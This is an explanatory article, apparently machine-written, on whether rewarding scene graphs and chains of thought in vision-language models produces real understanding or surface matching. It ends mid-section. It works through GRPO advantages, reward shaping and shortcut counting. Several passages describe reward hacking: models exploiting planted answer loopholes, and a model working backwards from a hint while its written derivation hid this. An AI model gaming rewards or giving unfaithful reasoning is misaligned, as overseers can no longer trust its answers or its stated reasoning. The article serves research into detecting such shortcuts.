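# Does rewarding structured intermediate reasoning teach models to understand, or to match surfaces?

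## Scene graphs, chains of thought and how they are rewarded

Many AI models write out some reasoning before they answer, and developers usually improve them by rewarding correct answers. Some developers also reward the reasoning. This is easiest when the reasoning takes a form that a program can check, such as a list of the objects in a photograph and their relative positions. Supporters expect a model trained this way to work out its answers from the structure of the problem. Critics expect it to produce well-formed structure to earn the reward but keep answering by shortcuts, which are rules that give right answers on the training data without the computation the task's designers intended.

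### What the model takes in and what it writes

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on these models, divides them into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins the two. A common kind of encoder cuts the image into small squares, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a vector (a list of numbers). At that size, a photograph of 640 by 480 pixels gives 1,200 squares. Further layers of the encoder let each vector incorporate information from the others, and the final vectors are the "visual tokens" that go to the language model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the joining mechanism as a projector, often an ordinary dense neural network, that maps the visual vectors into a form the language model can process alongside words.

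The language model then writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the image, the question and everything it has written so far. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. So whatever the model writes before its answer becomes part of the input for that answer.

A chain of thought is the text a model writes before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a series of intermediate reasoning steps in natural language that lead to the final output. In the paper's standard illustration, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three, and the model must work out how many he has now. The bare answer is 11. With a chain of thought, the model first writes that two cans of three make six balls, and that five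 plus six is 11. Wei and colleagues obtained such chains by putting a few worked examples into the prompt, with no extra training.

A model with a chain of thought first draws the chain *s* from p(*s* | image, question) and then the answer *a* from p(*a* | image, question, *s*). The second expression allows the answer to depend on the chain but doesn't require it to. The image and the question are still in the input, so the model can answer from those directly, or from the question alone, regardless of what it wrote in the chain. Wei and colleagues called the chain a window on how the model might have reached its answer, and added that a full account of the underlying computation remained an open question.

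### A mug and a laptop

A scene graph is a stricter kind of text. It lists the objects in an image, usually with their positions, and the relations between them. Take a photograph of a desk, 640 pixels wide and 480 high, with a mug to the left of a laptop. Its scene graph could look like this:

```
{"objects": [
    {"id": "mug.1",    "bbox": [90, 250, 190, 360]},
    {"id": "laptop.2", "bbox": [260, 140, 560, 380]}],
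 "relationships": [
    {"subject": "mug.1", "predicate": "left of", "object": "laptop.2"}]}
```

*Compile Scene Graphs with Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has its models fill in this layout. Each object has a numbered name, so that two mugs on one desk stay distinct, and a bounding box, the rectangle that encloses it. The box's four numbers give its upper left corner and then its lower right corner, in pixels from the top left of the image. Each relation is a triplet of subject, predicate and object.

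Mathematically, this is a directed graph G = (V, E), with the objects as nodes V and the relations as edges E. The direction of each edge matters. *Visual Genome* (Krishna, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a dog chasing a man and a man chasing a dog, which contain the same objects and the same verb. Similarly, swapping the mug and the laptop in the triplet above would make the graph describe a different photograph.

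The boxes and the relations partly repeat each other. The mug's right edge is at 190 and the laptop's left edge is at 260, so anyone with the boxes could work out "left of" without seeing the picture. "Holding" or "behind" doesn't follow from the boxes in the same way.

Scene graphs come from computer vision, where Justin Johnson and colleagues used them in 2015 to search for images by content. The year after, Krishna and colleagues built the large collection on which much later work rests. For each of 108,249 images, paid online workers described some 42 regions in short phrases such as "man jumping over a fire hydrant". The researchers took objects, attributes and relations out of those phrases, made a small graph for each region, and merged the small graphs into one for the whole image, with 21 objects and 18 relations on average. (An attribute is a property such as "yellow". The format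 above leaves attributes out.)

A program can mark a model's graph as right or wrong by comparing it with a human-made graph of this kind. Under the strictest rule that Chen and colleagues set out, a triplet is correct only if all three labels match the reference exactly and each box has an intersection over union above 0.5 with its reference box. Intersection over union is the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover between them. If a model draws the mug's box 20 pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 0.67 and the box passes. At 40 pixels it is 0.43 and the triplet fails, even though "mug, left of, laptop" is true. Chen and colleagues' score is the share of reference triplets that the model finds, so a true relation that the annotators left out, such as "laptop, right of, mug", earns nothing.

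### Training by example and training by reward

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example outputs. For the desk photograph, the example might be the graph above followed by an answer to a question. Training raises the probability the model gives each token of that text in turn. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) contrasts this token-by-token imitation with reinforcement learning, which evaluates whole responses and can also teach the model to avoid bad ones.

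When a model is fine-tuned on scene graphs, every token weighs the same, as Chen and colleagues point out. Writing "right of" where the example has "left of" counts as one wrong word among several dozen tokens, even though it reverses the meaning. Fine-tuning also does not directly use the overlap between boxes. If the target coordinate is 190, both 191 and 600 are simply wrong tokens.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and a scoring rule gives each one a number, called the reward. Training makes high-reward responses more likely and low-reward responses less likely, so what the model learns depends on what the scoring rule measures.

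An answer-only reward depends only on the final answer and sometimes the output format, such as whether the answer is where a program can find it. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), the reward is 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Training against such checks is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) write that such rules give clear verdicts without a human judge, but typically need problems with known answers. They add that a single verdict at the end of a long response is too sparse to correct the steps that led to it.

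An intermediate reward depends on the content of the reasoning or of an intermediate artefact. Here, an intermediate artefact means any structured output that the model writes before its answer and that a scorer can judge separately from the answer, such as a scene graph, an image caption or the trace of a program's execution.

Step-by-step supervision began in mathematics. By 2017, researchers had trained a model to write out solution steps, five years before prompting with worked examples made this common. They later built process reward models, which are trained to score the individual steps of a solution. Scene graphs joined this line of work in 2025, when Chen and colleagues rewarded vision-language models for the graphs they produced. The graph was the end product, and there was no question to answer. Later that year, Batra, Tu and colleagues (2025) placed the graph inside the reasoning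 in *SpatialThinker* and rewarded both the graph and the answer. To their knowledge, they were the first to combine the two through reinforcement learning on the model's own fresh responses. *Scene Graph Thinking* (2026) continues in this direction by rewarding the graph nodes that the reasoning passes through.

### Four responses to one question

All three of these projects use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, an algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for a mathematics model. The model writes a group of G responses to the same question, and the scoring rule gives them rewards r₁ to r_G. Each response then receives an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

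$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} (r_j - \mu)^2}$$

Here μ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation.

A positive advantage makes a response more likely in future, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero has no effect on its probability. The algorithm also limits how far one update can shift a token's probability and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. In the usual form, every token of a response gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to the graph or the answer.

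Suppose the question about the desk is "Is the mug to the left or to the right of the laptop?" A blind guess is right half the time. The model writes four responses, each with a graph and an answer, covering every combination of right and wrong. One scoring rule gives 1 point for a right answer. Another does the same and adds 0.5 for a right graph.

| Response | Relation in the graph | Answer | Answer-only reward | Advantage | Reward with graph bonus | Advantage |
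|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | mug left of laptop | left | 1 | +1 | 1.5 | +1.34 |
| B | mug right of laptop | left | 1 | +1 | 1 | +0.45 |
| C | mug left of laptop | right | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.45 |
| D | mug right of laptop | right | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.34 |

Under the answer-only rule, the rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Response B's graph puts the mug on the wrong side and its answer contradicts the graph, but training reinforces the whole response, including the graph, as much as it reinforces A. Response C's graph is correct, but training makes it less likely because the answer after it is wrong.

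With the bonus, the mean rises to 0.75 and the standard deviation to about 0.56. A is now well ahead of B. But B's reward of 1 is still above the mean, so its advantage is positive and the update still makes B more likely.

In this group, no fixed bonus for a right graph, however large, can discourage B's lucky answer without encouraging C's wrong one. If the bonus is *w*, the group's mean is (1 + *w*)/2, so B is (1 − *w*)/2 above the mean and C is the same amount below it. A bonus of 1 puts both at the mean. A bonus above 1 pushes B below the mean, but it also pushes C above it by the same amount.

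Each advantage is relative to the rest of the group, so a different mix of responses gives different advantages. If a group has three responses like A and one like B, all four answers are right, so the answer-only rule gives four advantages of zero and the model learns nothing from the question. With the bonus of 0.5, each A gets an advantage of +0.58 and B gets −1.73. The graph reward therefore matters most on questions that the model already answers correctly, where it is the only difference between the responses' rewards. On a hard question, B may be the only response with a right answer, and the update will then strongly reinforce it despite the bonus.

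Some programs compute the standard deviation with G − 1 in place of G, which shrinks the advantages in the table to ±0.87 in the first case and to ±1.16 and ±0.39 in the second. Some researchers don't divide by the standard deviation at all. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that dividing by a small standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all responses are right or nearly all are wrong. Whether this is a fault is debatable, because a hard question with a single right response may be especially useful to learn from.

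*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead criticises the common practice of adding several rewards together before the division. In a group of only two responses, A and D have rewards of 1.5 and 0, while B and D have 1 and 0. After the division, both pairs have the same advantages, so A's graph bonus makes no difference. *GDPO* computes a separate advantage for each kind of reward and then adds them, applying any weights at that stage. For the four responses in the table, with the graph at half weight, this gives +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 before a final rescaling across the whole batch. The order is the same as before, and B's advantage is still positive.

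Responses A and C have the right graph. Their advantages in the table sum to zero under the answer-only rule, so the group gives the model no net push toward right graphs. With the bonus they sum to +0.89, so the model is pushed toward drawing the scene correctly. Only responses A and D give answers that agree with their own graphs, though D's graph is wrong. Their advantages sum to zero under both rules. The bonus rewards a right graph and a right answer separately, and in this group neither rule gives the model any net push toward basing the answer on the graph. These sums are a rough guide, since real updates also depend on the length of each response and on how likely it was to begin with.

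## The argument for rewarding structure, and how to test it

Supporters of graph rewards hope for more than accurate graphs. They expect the rewards to produce better answers by way of better reasoning, and their argument has five premises:

1. An answer-only reward is the same for sound reasoning and for a shortcut that reaches the same answer.
2. A scorer can compare an intermediate artefact, such as a scene graph, with the truth.
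3. A model cannot easily earn a high score for the artefact without representing the structure of the problem.
4. The answer comes to depend on the artefact.
5. The gain carries over to questions and images unlike those in training.

### Objections to the premises

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) describes the problem in premise 1 as a risk of rule-based rewards, which is that incorrect reasoning may reach the right answer by chance and earn an undeserved high reward. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) adds that leaving the chain of thought unrewarded may lead to poor reasoning strategies. However, a blind guess about the mug is right half the time, while a model that locates both objects is nearly always right, so the sound method earns more reward over thousands of training questions. Premise 1 therefore applies fully only to shortcuts that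 do about as well as sound reasoning on those questions.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built such shortcuts on purpose in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*. They used GRPO to train language models on mathematics problems in which the question's index number was always the right answer. In another run, the checker accepted any answer divisible by 5 as well as the correct one. They continued each run until the model earned more reward than a model trained without the flaw. When they removed the index number, the model that had learned to rely on it failed.

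Scene graphs are a favourable case for premise 2 because large, though incomplete, annotated collections already exist. Free-form reasoning usually has no reference version. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, therefore had a language model judge which of two chains of thought was better. They collected 103,000 such pairs, trained a smaller model to reproduce the verdicts, and used its scores as an additional reward, with gains of up to 3.9%. These scores measure agreement with the judge. Two of the judge's four criteria concern efficiency, such as avoiding needless branches and repetition, and a chain can meet both and still be wrong.

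How hard it is to earn a high score without representing the structure (premise 3) depends on what the score covers. A model can hardly draw a box that passes the overlap test without locating the object. The relation is easier to guess, because a model could learn that mugs in desk photographs usually stand beside laptops and write that down without checking. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) raises the general objection that a model may learn to satisfy quirks of the evaluator when a reward is incomplete or poorly matched to the intended reasoning. This is a form of reward hacking, raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

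Premise 4 is the most open to challenge. The model can ignore the graph and answer from the image, and when the graph is wrong, doing so brings more answer reward. This is why response B about the mug received a higher reward than response D. When the graph is right, following it and looking directly at the image give the same answer and the same reward. Supporters can reasonably reply that if the graph is more accurate than the model's direct impression of the image, following it produces more right answers, and training will reinforce the habit. That is most plausible for crowded scenes and questions with several steps, and least plausible for simple scenes like the one with a mug and a laptop.

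Premise 5 concerns new cases. According to *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, shaping a model's behaviour with rewards does not by itself guarantee faithful reasoning on cases that differ systematically from those in training. A model could learn to draw excellent graphs of household photographs and still fail on floor plans.

Supporters could also give up premise 4 and claim only that practice at drawing graphs improves the visual features the model uses for every task. Its answers could then improve even if it never used the graph to produce them. The graph would be a training exercise rather than a step in the reasoning. Higher benchmark scores are compatible with either account.

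### What "understanding" could mean

People have long disputed whether right answers are enough for understanding. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a fixed length and looks up each reply. The table would be finite but far too large to build. The machine would seem as intelligent as a person from the outside, but Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

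In 2023, Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer reviewed the dispute as it applies to language models. They cited a survey in which researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. They suggested there may be several kinds of understanding, each suited to different problems.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models can correctly answer "keystone" questions, which are meant to reveal whether someone has grasped a concept, without understanding the concept. These questions usually work for people, because someone who can explain what "left of" means can also apply it. A model might define the term perfectly and then place a mug on the wrong side of a laptop.

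For questions about a scene, it is enough to say that a model understands a type of question to the extent that its answers come from the objects and relations that make them true, and remain right when the wording, the image or incidental clues change. A model may understand "left of" but not "behind". A shortcut relies on some other cue and fails when that cue is absent. Zhang, Liu and colleagues measure this by counting a response as shortcut reasoning if its answer passes the check when a hint or loophole is present but fails once it is removed.

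### Four tests

One test is to change the wording or the image. Rephrasing the question or recolouring the mug should not change the answer, while mirroring the photograph should reverse it. A model that relies on where mugs usually stand will give the same answer for a photograph and its mirror image, and will be right about only one of them. A model that guesses at random has about one chance in a million of getting both answers right for ten such pairs. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning in language models, describes a similar test in arithmetic. The models treated operations as if their order didn't matter, which worked on problems with a fixed template, but their performance collapsed when researchers shuffled the premises. This kind of test needs no access to the model's internals, but it catches only the shortcuts that someone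 has thought to disrupt. Block's machine would pass any variation that its table covers.

Trace validity means that the written steps are correct and follow from one another. Checking it for the desk photograph involves comparing the graph with the scene and confirming that the answer follows from the graph. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call this property soundness. They point out that a model can reason incorrectly, and an accurate account of its reasoning would then contain the mistakes. Trace validity therefore measures the quality of the text, not whether the text describes how the model reached its answer.

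To test causal dependence, a researcher changes the intermediate artefact and checks whether the answer changes as it should. If the researcher swaps the mug and the laptop in the graph and lets the model continue, a model that uses the graph will answer "right". The direction of the change matters, because any disturbance can make a model change its answer. A good control is an edit that shouldn't affect the answer, such as a small shift in both boxes. Barez and colleagues illustrate a lack of dependence with a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 cm, which makes the third side 13 cm and the perimeter 30 cm. If the prompt also contains the false sum "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", a model may work through the geometry correctly but copy the 32 without mentioning where it came from.

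The last test is to check inside the network for the intermediate result. To answer "In which city was the author of The Lord of the Rings born?", a model should first identify Tolkien. The survey by Pan and colleagues describes a study that decoded a model's internal activations on questions of this kind. When the model reasoned in steps, it built an internal representation of the linking entity (Tolkien in this example). On questions that invited shortcuts, it skipped that stage, and when the researchers removed the shortcuts, performance fell by nearly a factor of three. Finding a representation doesn't prove that the model uses it, though. The survey also cites work in which LLaMA-2 models reliably recalled the linking entity but often failed to apply it in the next step.

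### Two hard cases

Suppose a model settles on its answer first and then writes a perfect graph. It passes the test of trace validity, because the graph matches the photograph and the answer follows from the graph, but fails the test of causal dependence, because editing the graph would not change the answer. Barez and colleagues cite a real example in which researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation ending in 4, but an analysis of its internals showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 to reach 4.

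Early commitment to an answer can be measured. Zhang, Liu and colleagues stopped chains of thought at successive points and measured how concentrated the model's probabilities were on a few possible answers. This concentration tended to be high from early on in shortcut responses and to rise gradually in sound ones. In mathematics, their measure ranked a random shortcut response above a random sound one between 78% and about 90% of the time, depending on the type of shortcut, compared with 50% by chance. In code tasks, the range was 64% to 77%.

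But a model may also settle its answer early because the question is easy. In the mug example, the network may have computed from the image that the mug is on the left before it wrote the graph. Such a model would do well on mirrored photographs, and its activations would contain the positions of both objects. It would understand the scene in the sense defined above, even though its answer didn't depend on the graph, which was correct. A model that had settled the answer from the wording of the question would do badly on the mirrored photographs. So when a model settles its answer early, premise 4 is false, but the model may or may not understand the scene.

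Suppose the model writes a wrong graph but answers correctly. It fails on trace validity, but the reason matters. The error may be irrelevant to the question, as with the misplaced box, which fails the overlap test but still implies "left of". Or the graph may say "right of" while the model answers "left", in which case the model either guessed or read the image directly. Mirrored photographs would distinguish guessing from reading the image.

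Barez and colleagues call a related pattern silent error correction. In their example, a model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct 13 in a later step without comment. They add that the answer may still causally depend on the faulty step, which can help the model reach it. Likewise, the wrong graph may have helped the model find the mug and the laptop, even though it then wrote the wrong relation between them.

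A graph reward gives the perfect graph full marks and the wrong one few or none. Yet in both cases the model may have read the image correctly and answered without using the graph.

### What a bonus does to the best policy

Reward shaping adds rewards to guide a learner, and its well-known hazard is that the learner can collect the added rewards without completing the task. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a bicycle that must reach a goal. Every move loses 1 point and reaching the goal gains 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. A move forward now gains 2 points and a move back loses 1, so each round trip gains 1 point. With no limit on the number of trips, going back and forth gains more points than reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into the problem in 1998,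 when their simulated bicycle rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state *s*. A move from state *s* to state *s′* then earns an extra reward of

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

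where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Without discounting, γ is 1. If each step towards the goal raises the bicycle's potential by 3, a step forward earns an extra 3 and a step back loses 3. A round trip costs 2 points, exactly as it did before the shaping.

Without discounting, the extra rewards along a path from s₀ to s_T add up to Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), because the intermediate potentials cancel. The theorem requires the end state to have a potential of 0, so all paths from the same start receive the same total extra reward, −Φ(s₀), and their ranking doesn't change. For the general case, Klassen starts from Q\*(s, a), the highest total reward that the learner can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. Shaping turns it into Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s). The subtracted term is the same for every action, so the best action stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved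 that, without further assumptions about the task, any change to the rewards other than this kind of shaping or a positive linear rescaling can make a worse policy (a rule for choosing actions) rank highest.

For a language model, the state is the input plus the text so far, an action is the next token, and the end state is the finished response. Let the potential be 0.5 once the text contains a correct graph, and 0 before that and in the end state. Completing a correct graph then earns 0.5, and finishing the response takes the 0.5 away. A response with a correct answer therefore totals 1 point whether or not its graph is correct. The shaping could still help a method that assigns credit step by step, because it rewards progress before the answer. It would make no difference in the usual form of GRPO, which uses only the total reward.

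To favour sound answers over lucky ones, a bonus must therefore change which policy is best. The earlier bonus of 0.5 does this, because the model keeps it at the end. If the model can get everything right, the change is harmless, because the best policies still have perfect answers and now must have perfect graphs too. Otherwise, the model may earn more by giving up some correct answers for correct graphs, each worth half as much as a correct answer. For example, a model with 90% of its answers and 40% of its graphs right averages 1.10 points, while one with 80% of its answers and 70% of its graphs right averages 1.15. Training favours the second model even though fewer of its answers are right.

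*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes a similar point about milestone bonuses. Giving such a bonus only once prevents the endless accumulation seen with the bicycle, but it can still change which courses of action earn the most reward. Bonuses at every step are riskier because they can favour longer courses of action. A bonus for each correct relation, with no deduction for wrong ones, would likewise encourage long graphs.

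### Counting reasoning shortcuts

Researchers can work out exactly how much an answer-only reward leaves undetermined in a simple kind of model called a neuro-symbolic predictor. A neural network turns an image into labels, and a reasoning step derives the answer from those labels using known rules. Developers normally train the model on answers alone. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a way of labelling that achieves the best possible training score with labels that don't match the truth.

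Their main example is a self-driving car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. In the simplest version it may go otherwise. There are four true situations, and the network assigns each of them one of the same four as its predicted situation. This allows 4⁴ = 256 mappings from true to predicted situations. Writing α for the mapping and β for the rule, the number of mappings that always give the right action is

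$$\sum_{\alpha} \mathbb{1}\left\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every true situation } g \text{ in the training data}\right\}$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The count can be done by hand, by listing how many predictions are allowed for each true situation and multiplying down the column:

| True situation | Right action | Score the action only | Also score the pedestrian label | Score both labels |
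|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | go | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red light only | stop | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian only | stop | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Both | stop | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Possible mappings** | | **27** | **4** | **1** |

If only the action counts, the network must recognise an empty road with no red light, but it can confuse the three stop situations in any way. That leaves 27 possible mappings, of which 26 misread at least one situation. More training images of the same kinds would not help, since all 27 mappings always give the correct action. A later overview, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), gives the general rule that M situations with the same answer multiply the count by M^M. Ten such situations would multiply it by ten billion. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces these shortcuts to symmetries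 in the constraints. Here, the rule stays the same if "pedestrian" and "red light" trade places.

The misreadings matter when the task changes. Suppose an ambulance reuses the network with a new rule that lets it pass red lights in an emergency if nobody is in the road. If the network labels pedestrians as red lights, the ambulance will drive at them. Scoring the pedestrian label during training prevents this. The three faulty mappings that remain get the red light wrong only when a pedestrian is present, and the ambulance stops then anyway. Scoring the red-light label instead would also leave three faulty mappings, but in two of them the network fails to label the pedestrian whenever the light is red. So which part of an artefact the reward covers can matter more than how many errors it rules out.

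The count supports premises 1 and 2, but it also suggests an alternative remedy. Adding the question "Is there a pedestrian?" to the training set and rewarding only the answer removes the same mappings as scoring the pedestrian label. The overview has a similar example with handwritten digits. A network trained only on the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 can read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 and still get both sums right. Training it on products as well rules this out, because 3 times 6 isn't 20, although a network that swapped 4 and 5 would still get the right answers. A varied set of questions may therefore remove some of the same wrong mappings as a graph reward.

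The theory assumes that each image determines the true situation, that the right answer depends on the image only through that situation, and that the rule gives one answer per situation. This count also assumes that the network can learn any mapping and that training reaches the best possible score. Real networks may be more limited, which can reduce the number of shortcuts. For a task with two binary digits, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues count 15 shortcuts for an unrestricted network and one if the network must process each digit separately and in the same way. The count doesn't measure how likely training is to end in a shortcut, though the overview cites many benchmarks where this has happened.

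The result for scoring both labels also requires training images that cover all four situations. If a pedestrian and a red light never appear together in training, scoring both labels on every image still leaves four mappings, three of which misread the combination when it occurs. According to the overview, ruling out every shortcut may require labels for all combinations, whose number grows exponentially with the number of labels. In the experiments it summarizes, scoring the labels prevented all shortcuts on arithmetic and logic benchmarks but not on a driving benchmark.

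In a neuro-symbolic predictor of this kind, the reasoning step works from the labels, so premise 4 holds by design. A vision-language model that writes the labels as text and then chooses an action still has the image in its input. There are 16 combinations of a true situation and a written pair of labels. To earn full marks for both labels and action, the model must write the correct labels and choose the right action in the 4 combinations where they are correct. It could choose either action in the other 12, so 2¹² = 4,096 ways of choosing are compatible with full marks. One always follows the written labels, and another ignores them and goes by the image. To tell those two apart, a researcher has to put wrong labels into the model's text and see which action it chooses.

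## Two experiments on visual shortcuts: reworded questions and required captions

If an answer-only reward is the same for sound reasoning and for a shortcut, some models trained with it should fail when the shortcut's cue changes. Two studies from 2025 looked for such failures and found different results. In one, a model trained with answer-only GRPO handled reworded questions fairly well. In the other, answer-only GRPO barely improved a model on new benchmarks, and requiring the model to describe the image first helped.

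### From "closer" to "farther"

Ji, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Spatial Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, trained PaliGemma2-3B, a small vision-language model from Google, on SAT, a collection of spatial questions. They tested it on CV-Bench, a benchmark from *Cambrian-1* (2024). CV-Bench's depth questions ask which of two objects is closer to the camera, and its distance questions ask which of two objects is closer to a third. There are 600 of each, and a random guess is right half the time.

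One copy of the model learned by supervised fine-tuning and another by GRPO. The GRPO copy wrote only an answer, with no reasoning, and its reward depended on that answer. A reward for intermediate reasoning therefore can't explain this copy's robustness.

Most training questions used "closer" wording. For the out-of-distribution test, Ji and colleagues asked which object was farther and kept the images the same.

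| Task | Model | Original questions | Reworded questions | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Base model | 51.83% | 59.00% | +7.17 |
| Depth | Supervised fine-tuning | 61.67% | 56.33% | −5.34 |
| Depth | GRPO | 76.33% | 70.50% | −5.83 |
| Distance | Base model | 14.83% | 5.83% | −9.00 |
| Distance | Supervised fine-tuning | 59.50% | 47.47% | −12.03 |
| Distance | GRPO | 62.67% | 59.50% | −3.17 |

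Ji and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning encouraged the model to memorise surface patterns of language. They point out that the fine-tuned model scored below the base model on depth. But the difference is only 16 questions out of 600, which could easily be chance, and the GRPO model's score fell by slightly more. They also report that GRPO gained 19.5% over the base model on the reworded depth questions, which is a relative figure equal to 11.5 percentage points.

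Still, similar falls don't mean similar robustness. With two options, a model that overlooks the new wording gets a question wrong exactly when it would have got the original right. Suppose a model with original accuracy *a* overlooks the change on a share *q* of the questions and is as accurate as before on the rest. Its accuracy on the reworded questions is then

$$b = (1-q)\,a + q\,(1-a), \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{a-b}{2a-1}$$

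This gives 23% for the fine-tuned model and 11% for the GRPO model on depth, and 63% and 13% on distance. The estimates for the fine-tuned model are rough because its original accuracy was so close to 50%, but the results on both tasks support the conclusion that it relied more on the wording than the GRPO model did.

The base model's distance scores are oddly low. Random guessing would score 50%, and a model that always picked the wrong object should have scored very well once the question was reversed. Most of the base model's answers were probably in a format that the scoring program didn't accept, so some of the improvement on distance under both training methods may come from learning how to format an answer.

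Rewording a question also leaves visual shortcuts available. In a typical photograph of a room, the nearer of two objects on the floor appears lower in the frame. A model could choose the lower object for "closer" and the higher one for "farther", and do well on both versions of the question without estimating depth.

### Was it the method or the data?

The fine-tuned model's trouble may come from its training questions more than from supervised fine-tuning itself. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The training prompts always named the moves up, down, left and right. When the test prompt asked for the numbers 1 to 4 instead, the success rate fell to nearly zero. The researchers then kept the new instructions but accepted only the old words, and the models did about as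 well as on the original puzzles. The models could still solve the puzzle but were ignoring the changed instruction.

When Lin and colleagues gave the moves random names in each training example and explained the names in the prompt, the models did much better with unfamiliar commands. Adding some "farther" questions to PaliGemma2's training examples might likewise prevent much of its drop in performance.

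Reinforcement learning also tends to use more data. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used eight responses per mathematics question in their GRPO runs, while a typical fine-tuning set has one. When they fine-tuned on as many responses as GRPO had used, about 138,000, the models did as well as the GRPO model on other kinds of reasoning. They attribute this to the rarer solution methods in the larger set. This probably explains little about PaliGemma2, whose responses contained only answers, with no solution methods to vary.

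GRPO's results also depended on the details of the run. Ji and colleagues' first version scored 54.77% on CV-Bench as a whole, well below supervised fine-tuning at 66.79%. Their second version, which adapted more parts of the network and concentrated on questions where the responses in a group earned different rewards, reached 72.38%. The test with reworded questions includes only the second version.

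### Scene graphs without a graph reward

Ji and colleagues also tried scene graphs, but only by prompting, without rewarding the graph. They first asked the model for a graph of the objects, attributes and relations relevant to the question. In a second prompt, they supplied the image, the question and the graph, and asked for the answer.

| Model | Direct answer, CV-Bench | With scene graph |
|---|---|---|
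| Llama-4-Scout | 53.76% | 75.66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.54% | 68.08% |
| PaliGemma2-3B, base model | 52.16% | 53.57% |
| PaliGemma2-3B, supervised fine-tuning | 66.79% | 57.07% |

Llama-4-Scout, a much larger model from Meta, gained 21.9 points. Almost 10 of those points came from distance questions. Its direct score on those questions was 31.33%, again worse than guessing, so better formatting may explain some of the gain. But it also improved by 13 to 20 points on each of the other three tasks.

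The fine-tuned PaliGemma2 lost 9.7 points. Its counting accuracy fell from 65% to 40%, though its distance accuracy rose. The base version's counting accuracy also fell, by 27 points, so the most likely explanation is that a model this small writes poor graphs, which then lead it to wrong answers.

Asking for the graph and the answer in one prompt worked worse than asking for them in separate prompts. Ji and colleagues call this reward hacking, but prompting involves no reward. They also say the model jumped to the answer, which is a more useful description. When they put complete worked examples in the prompt, the model copied the example graphs almost word for word and changed only the answer. A graph copied from a different image can't have helped the model interpret the new image.

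This problem could also affect projects such as SpatialThinker, which reward a graph and an answer within a single response, although training may overcome it where prompting doesn't.

Using two prompts doesn't guarantee that the answer comes from the graph either. The model often included the answer in its first output, and the second step then mainly reformatted it. Plain descriptions also helped Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which improved from 61.30% to 72.70% on images of simple coloured shapes when it first described each object's colour, shape, size and position.

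### A caption before the reasoning

In *Visionary-R1*, Xia, Zang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 272,600 questions about charts, tables, diagrams, documents, mathematics and everyday scenes. When rewarded for accuracy and format, the model wrote short, uninformative reasoning, which was often enough to answer the easy training questions. One test question was how many shipments in a stem-and-leaf plot had exactly 56 boxes. The model wrote that it needed to look for the number 56 in the plot and answered 1, but the correct answer is 0.

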